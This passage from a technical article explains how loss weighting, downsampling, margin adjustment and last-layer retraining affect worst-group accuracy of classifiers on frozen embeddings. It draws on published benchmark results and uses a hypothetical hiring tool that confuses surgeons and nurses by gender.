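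Without the private coordinates, the maximum-margin head does not use gender. With them, it gives a new biography the score 0.24y + 0.58a, with occupation y and gender a coded ±1 as before. This head classifies all 20 training biographies correctly because it has memorised the two exceptions, but it labels every new female surgeon a nurse. Joint balancing would weight the exceptions nine times as heavily as the other biographies, but training would still produce the same head.

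Maximising the margin means finding the shortest coefficient vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A vector that relies on gender and memorises two exceptions has a squared length of about 6. One that ignores gender has a squared length of about 11, because the occupation coordinate is weak and the vector must also use the private coordinates for all 20 people.

Weights do matter at the start of training. On the first gradient step from zero, joint balancing exactly cancels the gradient on the gender coefficient, and a head stopped after that step would classify every new biography correctly. But the same step moves the two exceptions' private coefficients nine times as far as those of the other examples. The head soon fits the exceptions better than the other examples, and the gender coefficient starts to grow.

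Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, with random noise in place of private coordinates. When fewer than about one example in 2,000 contradicts the spurious feature and there are enough noise coordinates, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst cell. A reweighted classifier without the noise coordinates misclassifies less than a quarter of it.

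### Evidence from trained models

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights fades in practice. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relationship to that number. On average, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed about a given test image, compared with 78 percent of models that had the same weights but different random starting points. Flipping 5 percent of the training labels made little difference, because the networks could still fit all of them.

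The weights' effect faded slowly, however. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to stop mattering, and people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. An L2 penalty, which penalises large coefficients, restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory, since an L2 penalty stops the slope from growing and dropout doesn't. Byrd and Lipton point out that this creates an awkward practical problem, because the strength of the penalty now determines how much the weights count.

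Those networks learned their own embeddings. In a test much closer to the hiring tool, Sagawa and Raghunathan's team passed images from the Waterbirds dataset through a fixed pretrained network. The images show birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The team converted the network's output into between 1 and 10,000 random features and trained a reweighted logistic regression on them. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4 percent with 90 features. It reached at most 57.6 percent in models large enough to fit every training image, even though average accuracy improved with size.

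Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied the theory for weighted losses. For a linear classifier on separable data, they bound the distance from the maximum-margin direction after t steps by a constant times

(log n + D(p\*‖w) + M) / (γ log t)

Here γ is the maximum margin, M limits how extreme the weights can be, and D(p\*‖w) measures how far the weights w are from p\*, which puts its weight on the examples nearest the boundary. The weights appear only in the numerator, so they affect how fast training converges but not which classifier it converges to. Convergence is very slow. The bound takes until step one million to fall to half its value at step 1,000. Xu and colleagues find that the weights do help determine the final classifier when no linear boundary separates the data.

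So a head that can separate its training data may still respond to weights if training stops soon enough. Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers had not converged to the maximum-margin solution even after ten times the usual number of steps. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network distinguished the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by step 70. In their simplified model, the time needed to distinguish rare classes grows with the square root of the imbalance, so it is about three times as long here as for common classes, and suitable weights remove most of the delay. That model learns its embeddings as well as its head, so the exact times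 don't apply to a frozen network.

### Letting the weights change during training

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, adjusts the weights as it goes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out to minimise the average loss of whichever cell has the highest. Their algorithm keeps a weight q for each cell. At each step it picks a cell g at random, draws an example from it, computes the loss ℓ and then updates

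q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q ℓ), then divides every q by their sum

θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the two η's are step sizes. Cells with high losses gain weight, and the model then takes larger steps on their examples.

Group DRO minimises the loss in the worst group, so it doesn't help when the model can fit every training example and the loss is near zero in all groups. On CelebA, where each group is a combination of hair colour (the label) and gender (the spurious feature), ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted almost every training image, and both had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. Making the L2 penalty 1,000 times stronger raised Group DRO to 86.7 percent, while ordinary training fell to 37.8 percent. With early stopping, Group DRO reached 88.3 percent and ordinary training 25.0 percent. Both forms of regularisation kept the models from fitting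 every example, so reducing the loss in some groups meant accepting a higher loss in others, and Group DRO favoured the worst group.

With both methods tuned, Group DRO also beat weighting each cell by its inverse frequency, by 88.9 to 83.3 percent on CelebA, but those results are for whole networks. For a convex loss, which includes logistic loss with a linear head, the same paper proves that the Group DRO solution is also a minimiser under some fixed set of cell weights. Group DRO may save the company from searching for those weights, but any head it produces could also be produced with fixed weights.

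The same paper also reports that small cells lose more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with a strong penalty, accuracy dropped 15.4 points for the smallest cell, which had 56 training images, and 1.0 point for the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each cell's loss, where n_g is the cell's size and C is a constant, gives small cells extra priority. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent.

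### The weight that equalises errors

Many heads have more training examples than dimensions, but not vastly more. Stromberg and colleagues calculate how large the weight should be in this middle range. They assume two classes, each a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in every direction, and a linear head trained with squared loss. A share p of the n examples belongs to the minority class, and n and d grow together with δ = d/n fixed below 1. If majority examples have a weight of 1, the minority weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

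r + (r − 1)δ / (2p − δ), where r = (1 − p)/p

The usual weight is r, the ratio of the class sizes. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, r is 4, but the equal-error weight is 4 + 3 × 0.2/0.2 = 7.

The formula simplifies to something easier to remember:

(majority examples − d/2) / (minority examples − d/2)

In a dataset of 1,000 examples with 200 dimensions, the two classes have 800 and 200 examples. Subtracting 100 from each count leaves 700 and 100, a ratio of 7 to 1.

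The subtraction comes from overfitting. An example's leverage is how far its own fitted score moves when its label changes. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and adds up to about d over the training set. An example with leverage h has a training error (the gap between score and label) only 1 − h times as large as it would be if the head had not been trained on it. Stromberg and colleagues' equations imply that each class has half the total leverage when the error rates are equal. Here that is 100 per class, an average of 0.5 for each of the 200 minority examples and 0.125 for each of the 800 majority examples. Training therefore shrinks the minority's errors to half the size they would have on unseen examples, and the majority's to seven eighths. To compensate, the weight has to rise from 4, the ratio of the class sizes, to 4 × 0.875/0.5 = 7.

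Weighting has a limit because no example's leverage can exceed 1, so a minority class with fewer than d/2 examples can't have a total leverage of d/2. Once δ exceeds 2p, the minority's error rate stays higher than the majority's, however large the minority's weight.

The table applies the equations to p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, with each class centre one standard deviation from the midpoint between the two centres. A head that used the best direction would misclassify 15.9 percent of each class.

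| | Minority misclassified | Majority misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 48.1% | 6.5% |
| Minority weight 4 | 27.0% | 18.5% |
| Minority weight 7 | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Downsampling | 28.2% | 28.2% |

Raising the minority's weight from 4 to 7 lowers its error by 3.5 points and raises the majority's by 5. If the classes are twice as far apart, the same change lowers the minority's error by only 0.1 points and raises the majority's by 1.4, which hardly seems worthwhile. Stromberg and colleagues show that when the classes are very well separated, training without weights gives a lower worst-class error than the equal-error weight does, though both errors are tiny.

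They tested the formula on photographs by fine-tuning a network and then retraining its last layer on small held-out samples. The tasks included recognising straight hair in CelebA (21 percent of images) and telling planes (9 percent) from trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection. For d, they used an "effective" dimension, the number of principal components needed to capture 99 percent of the variance, because the embedding's full dimension would have been far too pessimistic. The effective dimension was only 3 for CelebA and 2 for planes and trucks.

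For 20 training images, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 for straight hair and 21.5 for planes, compared with the usual ratios of 3.8 and 10.1. The larger weights gave better worst-class accuracy in both tests, although the results for planes were noisy because 20 images include only one or two planes. For deer and horses, with an effective dimension of 9 and 17 percent of images in the minority, 20 images is below the limit. As expected, the two error rates did not become equal at any weight up to 60.

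The tests support the general pattern, but the effective dimension is a rule of thumb. When squared loss is fully minimised, every direction in which the data vary counts, however small the variance. The rule probably works because training stops before the head makes much use of the low-variance directions. The networks had also just been fine-tuned on the same tasks, which tends to concentrate the useful information in a few directions. That information may be much less concentrated in a general-purpose text embedding.

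### Downsampling and larger margins

In the table, downsampling closes the gap but leaves the minority slightly worse off than a weight of 4 does. It discards 600 of the 1,000 examples, which raises the ratio of dimensions to examples from 0.2 to 0.5. In general the ratio becomes δ/(2p), so it passes 1 exactly when weights can no longer equalise the errors. Upsampling is equivalent to weighting on average, so it has the same limit.

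When the head can separate the data, the comparison reverses, because downsampling changes which examples the maximum-margin classifier has to fit. If the company keeps one biography per cell from its 20, relying on gender no longer reduces the number of biographies the head must memorise, so the maximum-margin head ignores gender and classifies every new biography correctly. Sagawa and colleagues found the same advantage for downsampling in full networks. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4 percent of CelebA had a worst-group accuracy of 84.9 percent, compared with 74.4 percent for the best reweighted network trained on all of it. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that discarding examples of one class changed their networks' predictions, while weights meant to counteract the resulting imbalance did not.

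Another option is to keep all the data and demand larger margins for rare examples. A cost-sensitive support vector machine does this directly, by requiring a margin of at least k for the minority and 1 for the majority. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, get the same effect from gradient descent with their vector-scaling loss:

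ω · log(1 + e^(ι − Δ·margin))

Each class or cell has its own weight ω, additive term ι and factor Δ. When the data are separable, ω and ι do not affect the final direction, for the reason given earlier. Δ does, because it multiplies the margin, so its effect grows with the margin. Kini and colleagues prove that, as the limit on the coefficients' size is relaxed, the head's direction approaches that of the cost-sensitive machine with k equal to the majority's Δ divided by the minority's.

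In the ten-person example, k = 3 moves the final cut-off from 0 to −0.5, where it is three times as far from the surgeon as from the nurses. In the 20-biography example, requiring a margin about 4.3 times as large for the two exceptions brings the gender coefficient to zero without discarding any biographies.

The adjustment favours the majority early in training. While all scores are near zero, Δ acts like an ordinary weight, and the minority has the smaller Δ. Kini and colleagues include the additive term partly to counteract this. The company also has to tune k on held-out data, since no obvious ratio of margins gives equal error rates.

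When there are far more examples than dimensions, either the usual weight ratio or downsampling works. When the two numbers are comparable but the minority has well over d/2 examples, a larger weight is better, and downsampling discards data the head needs. With fewer minority examples than that, the company can reduce the dimension, add a strong penalty or adjust the margins. If the head fits every training example, weights have a lasting effect only with early stopping or a penalty, while downsampling and margin adjustments work without either.

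### A 768-dimensional embedding

Suppose the company's text network produces 768 numbers per biography, a common size. Stromberg and colleagues' theorem concerns two classes, and the hiring data have four cells, but the example's symmetry lets us treat the four cells as two classes. As in case 1, we assume that each occupation's embeddings have the same distribution for both genders and that the head receives gender as an input. The theorem's two classes then correspond to the biographies that fit the stereotype and those that contradict it, with p = 0.1, and its intercept corresponds to the gender coefficient.

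| Training biographies | Exceptions to the stereotype | Usual weight ratio | Equal-error weight ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 9 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 14.0 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 9 | 35.5 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 9 | 201 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 9 | none |

The formula's limit is 384 exceptions, half the number of dimensions. Just above that limit, the formula is too sensitive to be useful, because ten more or ten fewer exceptions would drastically change the ratio of 201. With even less data, the head can separate the training set. This happened at about 0.45 dimensions per example in one of Kini and colleagues' simulations. For 768 dimensions, that would mean roughly 1,700 biographies, though the number depends on how distinct the occupations are.

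All of this assumes that the head uses all 768 dimensions. If the company first reduced the embeddings to their 50 leading principal components, a ratio of only 9.4 would be enough with 5,000 biographies. But the reduction might discard directions that contain information about women's occupations, especially if most of the biographies are men's. The company could check by measuring accuracy in each cell on held-out biographies. However, holding out half of the 5,000 would leave about 250 exceptions for training, too few for any weight to equalise the errors in the full embedding.

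## Rebalancing the last layer against spurious correlations

Reweighting did best in case 1, where the embedding separated surgeons from nurses equally well for both genders and the head went wrong only by using gender as a shortcut. Most of the experimental evidence for reweighting comes from datasets that researchers chose or built to have this kind of problem, and many papers use the same four.

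The task in Waterbirds is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95 percent of the training birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA's usual task is to recognise blond hair, and blond men make up about 1 percent of the images. CivilComments is a collection of online comments. In its training data, 58 percent of toxic comments mention an identity such as "female" or "Muslim", compared with 38 percent of other comments. In each MultiNLI sentence pair, the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. About three quarters of the training pairs with a negation word such as "no" or "never" are contradictions.

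### Deep feature reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed deep feature reweighting, which later papers treat as the standard method. The name is slightly misleading here because the method balances the cells by downsampling, without weighting examples. "Reweighting" refers to the head's coefficients.

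1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, without weights or group labels. The researchers started from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, and from BERT for text.
2. Throw away the head and freeze the rest of the network, the encoder, which produces the embeddings.
3. Take held-out examples whose groups are known. Keep every example from the smallest cell and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
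4. Compute the embeddings of these examples, rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the drawing and fitting ten times and average the ten heads.

On Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 examples to fit a head with 2,048 coordinates. As explained in the previous section, downsampling still works in this setting, while weights tend to lose their effect. The L1 penalty and averaging over draws also help. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.9 to 87.7 percent. On CelebA, it was 85 percent with a single draw and 88.6 percent with an average of three.

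| | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, Group DRO | Worst group, deep feature reweighting | Overall accuracy, ordinary training / deep feature reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% / 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% / 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% / 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% / 87.2% |

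These are large gains for a method that retrains one layer. Group DRO does about as well, but it needs a group label for every training example and several full training runs for tuning. The last column weights each cell by its share of the training data. Accuracy falls there, as in case 1, because the shortcut was a useful clue on data like the training data.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried upsampling, keeping all the held-out data and drawing from each cell equally often. On CelebA this gave only 67.7 percent, against 88.3 for the full method. The two heads differed in other details of training, but downsampling without the L1 penalty still reached 86.0 percent, so the penalty explains little of the difference. Weights can work as well if a penalty keeps the coefficients small. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave every cell the same total weight in a logistic regression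 with an L2 penalty, and reached 92.5 percent on Waterbirds and 89.4 on CelebA, using encoders trained with their own method.

### What the encoder had already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that rebalancing the last layer should be enough because ordinary training teaches the network the useful feature almost as well as balanced training would. In their account, the last layer then relies too much on the spurious feature.

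They tested this by showing Waterbirds networks the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8 percent with natural backgrounds and 93.7 percent with grey ones. A network trained on images whose background perfectly predicted the label scored 38.4 percent with natural backgrounds but 94 percent with grey. Training on grey images from the start gave 95.5 percent, so learning the shortcut had harmed the encoder very little. They also found that a network's score for an image was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A linear head can correct that kind of error by giving the background less weight.

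The most striking test left the rare cells out of the encoder's training data and used them only to fit the new head. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9 to 89.9 percent on Waterbirds, from 21.7 to 89.0 on CelebA and from 8.4 to 66.5 on CivilComments. The CelebA encoder was trained without any images of blond men, but it still supplied the information needed to recognise them.

This also explains why the method uses held-out data. An encoder that has trained on a rare example has partly memorised it, so the example's embedding no longer resembles those of new examples from the same cell. On CelebA, a balanced head fitted to the encoder's own training data reached only 80.7 percent. Wang and colleagues measured a bigger loss on Waterbirds, where held-out data gave 92.5 percent and training data 73.8. On CelebA, whose smallest cell is much larger, they found a difference of less than 2 points.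 The hiring company's text network never trained on the company's occupation labels, so the company can fit the head to all its labelled biographies except those it needs for tuning and testing.

But in one experiment with coloured handwritten digits, rebalancing worked less well when colour predicted the label more reliably. Worst-group accuracy after rebalancing was 93.8 percent when the correlation between colour and label was 0.8, and 80.4 percent when it was 0.995. An encoder trained with no correlation gave 94.5 percent. So a sufficiently reliable shortcut misleads the head and also causes the encoder to learn less about the digits.

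A harder test used images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit always matched the label, the encoder was about as useful for telling cars from trucks as one trained only on digits, which reached 61.4 percent. Rebalancing the last layer could therefore do little to improve predictions from that embedding.

Reliance on texture is a more realistic example. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies it by shape only 21.4 percent of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0 percent, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 percent.

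### Why retraining on unbalanced data seemed to help

In 2023, Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that last-layer retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They called this a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, later set out to explain it.

Their first idea involved neural collapse, in which the embeddings of all training examples in a class shrink towards the class average late in training. The largest group in each class would dominate its average. On CelebA, the average for "blond" would mostly reflect blond women, and a last layer trained to separate the class averages would inherit the bias. Held-out embeddings don't collapse, so a last layer retrained on them might learn a maximum-margin boundary that ignores gender.

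To test this, they measured the scatter of embeddings within classes relative to the scatter between class averages:

NC₁ = trace(Σ_within Σ_between⁺) / number of classes

Each Σ is a covariance matrix and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse. NC₁ falls to zero when the classes collapse completely. Calculating NC₁ exactly for ResNet-50 would have taken about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it from random vectors, which needed only a few megabytes.

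Neither half of the hypothesis held. NC₁ did not approach zero on any of the four datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and its training and held-out values stayed within a factor of ten of each other. Retrained heads were still far from the maximum-margin solution, and the smallest margin in a cell was a poor predictor of that cell's test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53.

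They settled on a much simpler explanation, based on how well balanced the held-out set is. They varied the size of the rare cells from 5 to 100 percent of the common ones, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it tended to hurt when the held-out set was worse balanced. The results closely tracked those of ordinary training on data with the same balance, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. With the datasets' natural proportions and no balancing, retraining did not clearly improve results on any of the four datasets.

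Several choices in the 2023 study explain why retraining the last layer helped even though the study balanced only the classes, not the groups. Balancing classes can partly balance groups too. On CelebA, making blond and non-blond images equally common raises the share of blond men from about 0.9 to 3 percent. The study had also upsampled the rare class when training the full network, which harms full networks on CelebA and CivilComments, so retraining started from a weak baseline and had more room to improve. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set.

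Hill and colleagues give a similar account of automatic feature reweighting, another method that works without group labels for the examples it trains on. It fits the new head with weights

ω_i ∝ β_y · exp(−γ p_i)

where p_i is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β_y balances the classes, and γ controls how strongly errors count. With γ = 4, an example that the network got badly wrong (p = 0.1) has about 30 times the weight of an easy one (p = 0.95). A network that relies on a shortcut makes most of its mistakes on the exceptions, so these weights favour the rare cells without anyone having to identify them. With γ = 0, the method reduces to class balancing.

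The hiring company could use this formula if it didn't know people's genders, but its weights don't depend on why the network made a mistake. A biography with the wrong occupation label also has a low p and would get a large weight.

Hill and colleagues conclude that deep feature reweighting probably sets the upper limit for last-layer methods that lack group labels. They did find that retraining helped in one case, when a poor choice of class balancing had damaged the full network. Class-balanced retraining of the head then recovered roughly the accuracy of the best choice. The damage came from instability in training the full network, which fitting a linear head to a fixed embedding avoids.

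### Frozen encoders that never trained on the task

In nearly all of these experiments, the encoder was first trained on the task itself, with thousands of labelled birds, faces or comments, before it was frozen. The hiring company's text network has had no such training on occupations.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method without this step, using a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. A balanced head reached 88.7 percent on Waterbirds and 73.1 percent on CelebA, compared with 92.9 and 88.3 percent after training on the task. ImageNet includes many birds, which may be why the drop was smaller on Waterbirds.

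Basu, Mallick and Babu focus on this setting in *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks* (2024). They consider encoders that a company can't retrain because the encoders are too large or available only through a paid interface. Their head is slightly more flexible than the hiring tool's, with a hidden layer of 128 units between the embedding and the linear classifier. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with two frozen encoders, the small ResNet-18 and the much larger ViT-H.

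| Data used to train the head | ResNet-18 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions removed | 18.2% | 80.1% |
| Original | 38.9% | 88.0% |
| Cells balanced | 83.6% | 92.4% |

Balancing more than doubled ResNet-18's worst-group accuracy, so its embedding contained plenty of information about birds that the unbalanced head had not used. ViT-H hardly needed help. (It may have needed even less than the table suggests, because another table in the same paper puts its unbalanced score at 91.1 percent.)

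A good encoder doesn't always make the problem go away. On CelebA hair colour, the same ViT-H with an unbalanced head had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7 percent. Its embeddings did contain the necessary information, because an existing method called Contrastive Adapter reached 82.2 percent with them. That method trains a small network on top of the frozen encoder to bring together examples of the same class that look different. An encoder can therefore make one shortcut nearly irrelevant and still leave a head vulnerable to another, so the company can't judge its text network by how it performs on someone else's benchmark.

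In a further experiment, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA to predict gender, froze it, and then trained a head on it to recognise blond hair. Balancing the groups raised worst-group accuracy from 6.5 to 43.3 percent, which is still below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Average accuracy over the four groups was 58.0 percent with balancing. Balancing made gender less useful as a shortcut, but the encoder's output contained little information about hair for the head to use instead. An encoder trained to recognise smiles, which are less correlated with gender, gave a worst-group accuracy of 46.3 percent without group balancing.

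### Margins in place of group labels

To balance the cells, the company has to know which cell each biography belongs in. Basu and colleagues propose a method for cases where it doesn't know.

They first train a deliberately biased head, then cluster the training examples by the outputs of its hidden layer. A very strong L2 penalty pushes the head to rely on the shortcut, much as a stronger penalty lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training in Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiment. Because the head is biased, each cluster should contain mostly examples that share the spurious feature, such as men or women.

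Finally, they train a new head. Its score for class c on an example in cluster k is

s · cos(θ_c + 1 − m_ck)

where θ_c is the angle between the example's hidden-layer output and the coefficients for class c, m_ck is the share of the cluster that belongs to class c, and s is a fixed scale. If a cluster is 10 percent blond, the "blond" score carries a handicap of 0.9 radians and the "not blond" score one of only 0.1. A blond man in that cluster therefore adds to the loss until the head places him very firmly on the blond side. They also add some random noise to the shares, because the clusters match the true groups only roughly.

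Ordinary weights gradually lose their effect on separable data because the scores grow without limit, and the fixed scale prevents this growth. With ResNet-18, using the cluster shares as weights on the loss gave 70.2 percent on Waterbirds and 69.4 percent on CelebA, while using the same shares as margins gave 80.3 and 81.6 percent. A margin of 0.5 for every class gave only 55.8 and 34.4 percent, so most of the benefit comes from adapting the margins to the clusters.

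| Worst-group accuracy | No correction | Contrastive Adapter | Cluster-based margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-18 | 38.9% | 67.6% | 80.3% |
| Waterbirds, CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B | 59.7% | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-H | 91.1% | 86.1% | 89.2% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 27.2% | 78.4% | 81.6% |
| CelebA, CLIP ResNet-50 | 36.1% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| CelebA, ViT-B | 31.7% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
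| CelebA, ViT-H | 6.7% | 82.2% | 62.9% |

On the frozen ResNet-18, the margins also beat deep feature reweighting, which reached 74.7 percent on Waterbirds and 73.3 percent on CelebA even though it used group labels. But they fell short of the 83.6 percent achieved by balancing the Waterbirds training data directly. They made results slightly worse for ViT-H on Waterbirds, where there was little bias to correct. This fits the method's stated assumption that the encoder already captures the bias in the training data.

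The method is claimed to work without group labels, and it isn't given any, but the researchers chose its settings by accuracy on a validation set with equal numbers from each group. Someone has to know the groups to assemble such a set.

Results were much weaker on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The task was to predict one of five race categories, with gender as the spurious feature. The margins raised worst-group accuracy from 13.6 to 32.3 percent, but average accuracy over the ten race-gender groups rose only from 40.5 to 40.7 percent, so the method had mostly moved errors from one group to another.

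### Do methods that change the features do better?

Newer methods often try to improve the encoder as well as the head. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give a formula that shows what this might achieve. In their simplified model,

worst-group error = Φ(½ r_s S − ½ r_c C)

S is the distance between the average embeddings of two groups with the same label, and C is the distance between the average embeddings of two labels within the same group, both relative to the spread of the embeddings. The terms r_s and r_c measure how closely the head's direction aligns with each of these differences. Rebalancing the head changes only r_s and r_c. In case 1, C is 3, and a balanced head has r_s = 0 and r_c = 1, which gives an error rate of Φ(−1.5), or 6.7 percent. Reducing the error further requires changing the encoder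 to increase C.

The SCER method adds terms to the training loss that reward the network for relying on C and penalise it for relying on S. It needs a group label for every training example.

Wang and colleagues' ProME compares how close each training example's embedding is to its own class's average and to the other class's average, then splits the data in half according to the difference. It trains the encoder to perform similarly on both halves. Finally, it uses held-out data with group labels to fit a balanced head to each of several saved versions of the encoder, and keeps the best encoder-head pair.

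| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting (2022) | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| SCER (2025) | 91.2% | 91.4% | – |
| ProME (2026) | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

On Waterbirds, changing the features has barely improved on the results that rebalancing the last layer achieved four years earlier. On CelebA the gain is 1 to 3 points, and the 3-point gain requires group labels for the whole training set. The improvement is large only on CivilComments, but Wang and colleagues took the scores of competing methods from earlier papers, so the methods were not compared under the same conditions.

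Their controlled experiments make it hard to credit even that improvement to better features. They trained Waterbirds encoders in four different ways, and worst-group accuracy ranged over 12.2 points before they rebalanced the heads but only 1.25 points afterwards, from 90.3 to 91.6 percent. It was 90.7 percent without the penalty meant to make the encoder treat both halves alike, and 90.3 percent with it. On CivilComments, in shorter training runs, rebalancing shrank the range from 10.0 points to 0.3. If four ways of learning features give nearly the same accuracy after rebalancing, the way ProME learns its features probably isn't the source of an 8.6-point lead. Choosing among several encoders after rebalancing did seem to help on CelebA, where it raised accuracy from 86.9 to 89.3 percent.

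MultiNLI is the clearest exception among the older results. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, beat deep feature reweighting there by 3 points. Cells of equal size may be the wrong target for this dataset. Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the cells became more equal, and they cite work showing the best mix for MultiNLI contains more of the majority groups. In their tests of class balancing, ordinary training also did better on MultiNLI than any form of retraining.

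These comparisons all use encoders trained on the task. For a generic encoder, the difference between 73.1 and 88.3 percent on CelebA suggests there is more to gain from changing the features, for example by fine-tuning the whole encoder.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

A lead of one or two points means little when the scores reported for the same baseline differ by much more from paper to paper. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 91.4 percent in the comparisons by Kirichenko and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, but 78.6 percent in the one by Park and colleagues. For ordinary training on CelebA, the figures are 46.9 percent in the first two and 62.6 percent in the third. Researchers often copy such numbers from earlier work, so a method's apparent advantage can depend on which paper its competitors' scores came from.

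Some Waterbirds images are mislabelled, as Hill and colleagues note, though they kept the standard labels for their own results. The best scores are now around 93 percent, so some of the remaining predictions counted as errors may be correct. The validation set is also better balanced than the training set, which favours any method that fits its head to validation data.

CivilComments exists in two versions. One merges all identities into a single feature, which gives four cells. The other keeps eight identities separate, which gives 16 overlapping cells. The lowest of 16 accuracies will usually be lower than the lowest of four, but it isn't always clear which version a score refers to. For example, Hill and colleagues list Kirichenko and colleagues among those who merge the identities, while Kirichenko and colleagues describe reporting accuracy on the worst of the 16 cells.

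Results for the same encoder can also conflict across benchmarks. ViT-H needs almost no correction on Waterbirds, but on CelebA it is the worst of the four encoders that Basu and colleagues tested.

For the hiring company, the text datasets are probably the better guide, and their results are less encouraging than those from the photographs. After deep feature reweighting, accuracy in the worst cell was only 1.3 points below overall accuracy in Waterbirds and 3 points below in CelebA. The gap was 7.4 points in MultiNLI and 17.1 in CivilComments, even though the head had trained on balanced cells. Some of that may come from taking the minimum over many cells. But even when the head no longer gains from using the shortcut, it can still fail one group because the embedding contains less information about that group's labels.

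## Embeddings that serve one group worse

If a gap between groups remains after balanced training, the embedding may hold too little information about one group's labels, or the chosen head may fail to use the information it holds. The gap alone does not show which. Studies of biased encoders have not always distinguished between these explanations.

### Balanced heads on biased encoders

In *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022) studied deep metric learning, which trains an encoder to place images of the same class close together and images of different classes far apart. One of their datasets, CUB200, contains photographs of 200 bird species in roughly equal numbers. They removed 90 percent of the training images for 50 randomly chosen species, added images of the other 150 to keep the total the same, and trained a ResNet-50 encoder on this unbalanced set.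 They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on its embeddings of the original dataset. They repeated this for ten random choices of species.

Logistic regression trained on balanced data was only 1.4 percentage points less accurate on the chosen species than on the rest when the encoder had also trained on balanced data. The gap was 13.1 points when the encoder had trained on unbalanced data. The unbalanced encoder's embedding was clearly worse for the rare species. Their images were 21 points less likely than those of common species to have a nearest neighbour of the same species, compared with about 2 points for the balanced encoder. Dullerud and colleagues conclude that this bias "cannot be addressed at the level of downstream classifiers".

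The paper's appendix suggests that conclusion is too strong. The table compares several classifiers trained on embeddings from the same unbalanced encoders. The last two columns are estimated from the first two, assuming that rare species make up a quarter of the test images.

| Classifier on the frozen embedding | Overall accuracy | Gap (points) | Common species | Rare species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
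| Logistic regression | 82.7% | 13.1 | 86% | 73% |
| Logistic regression with oversampling | 82.8% | 13.1 | 86% | 73% |
| Support vector machine | 82.0% | 4.3 | 83% | 79% |
| Separate heads for rare and common species | 80.9% | 0.3 | 81% | 81% |
| Random forest | 73.5% | 32.5 | 82% | 49% |

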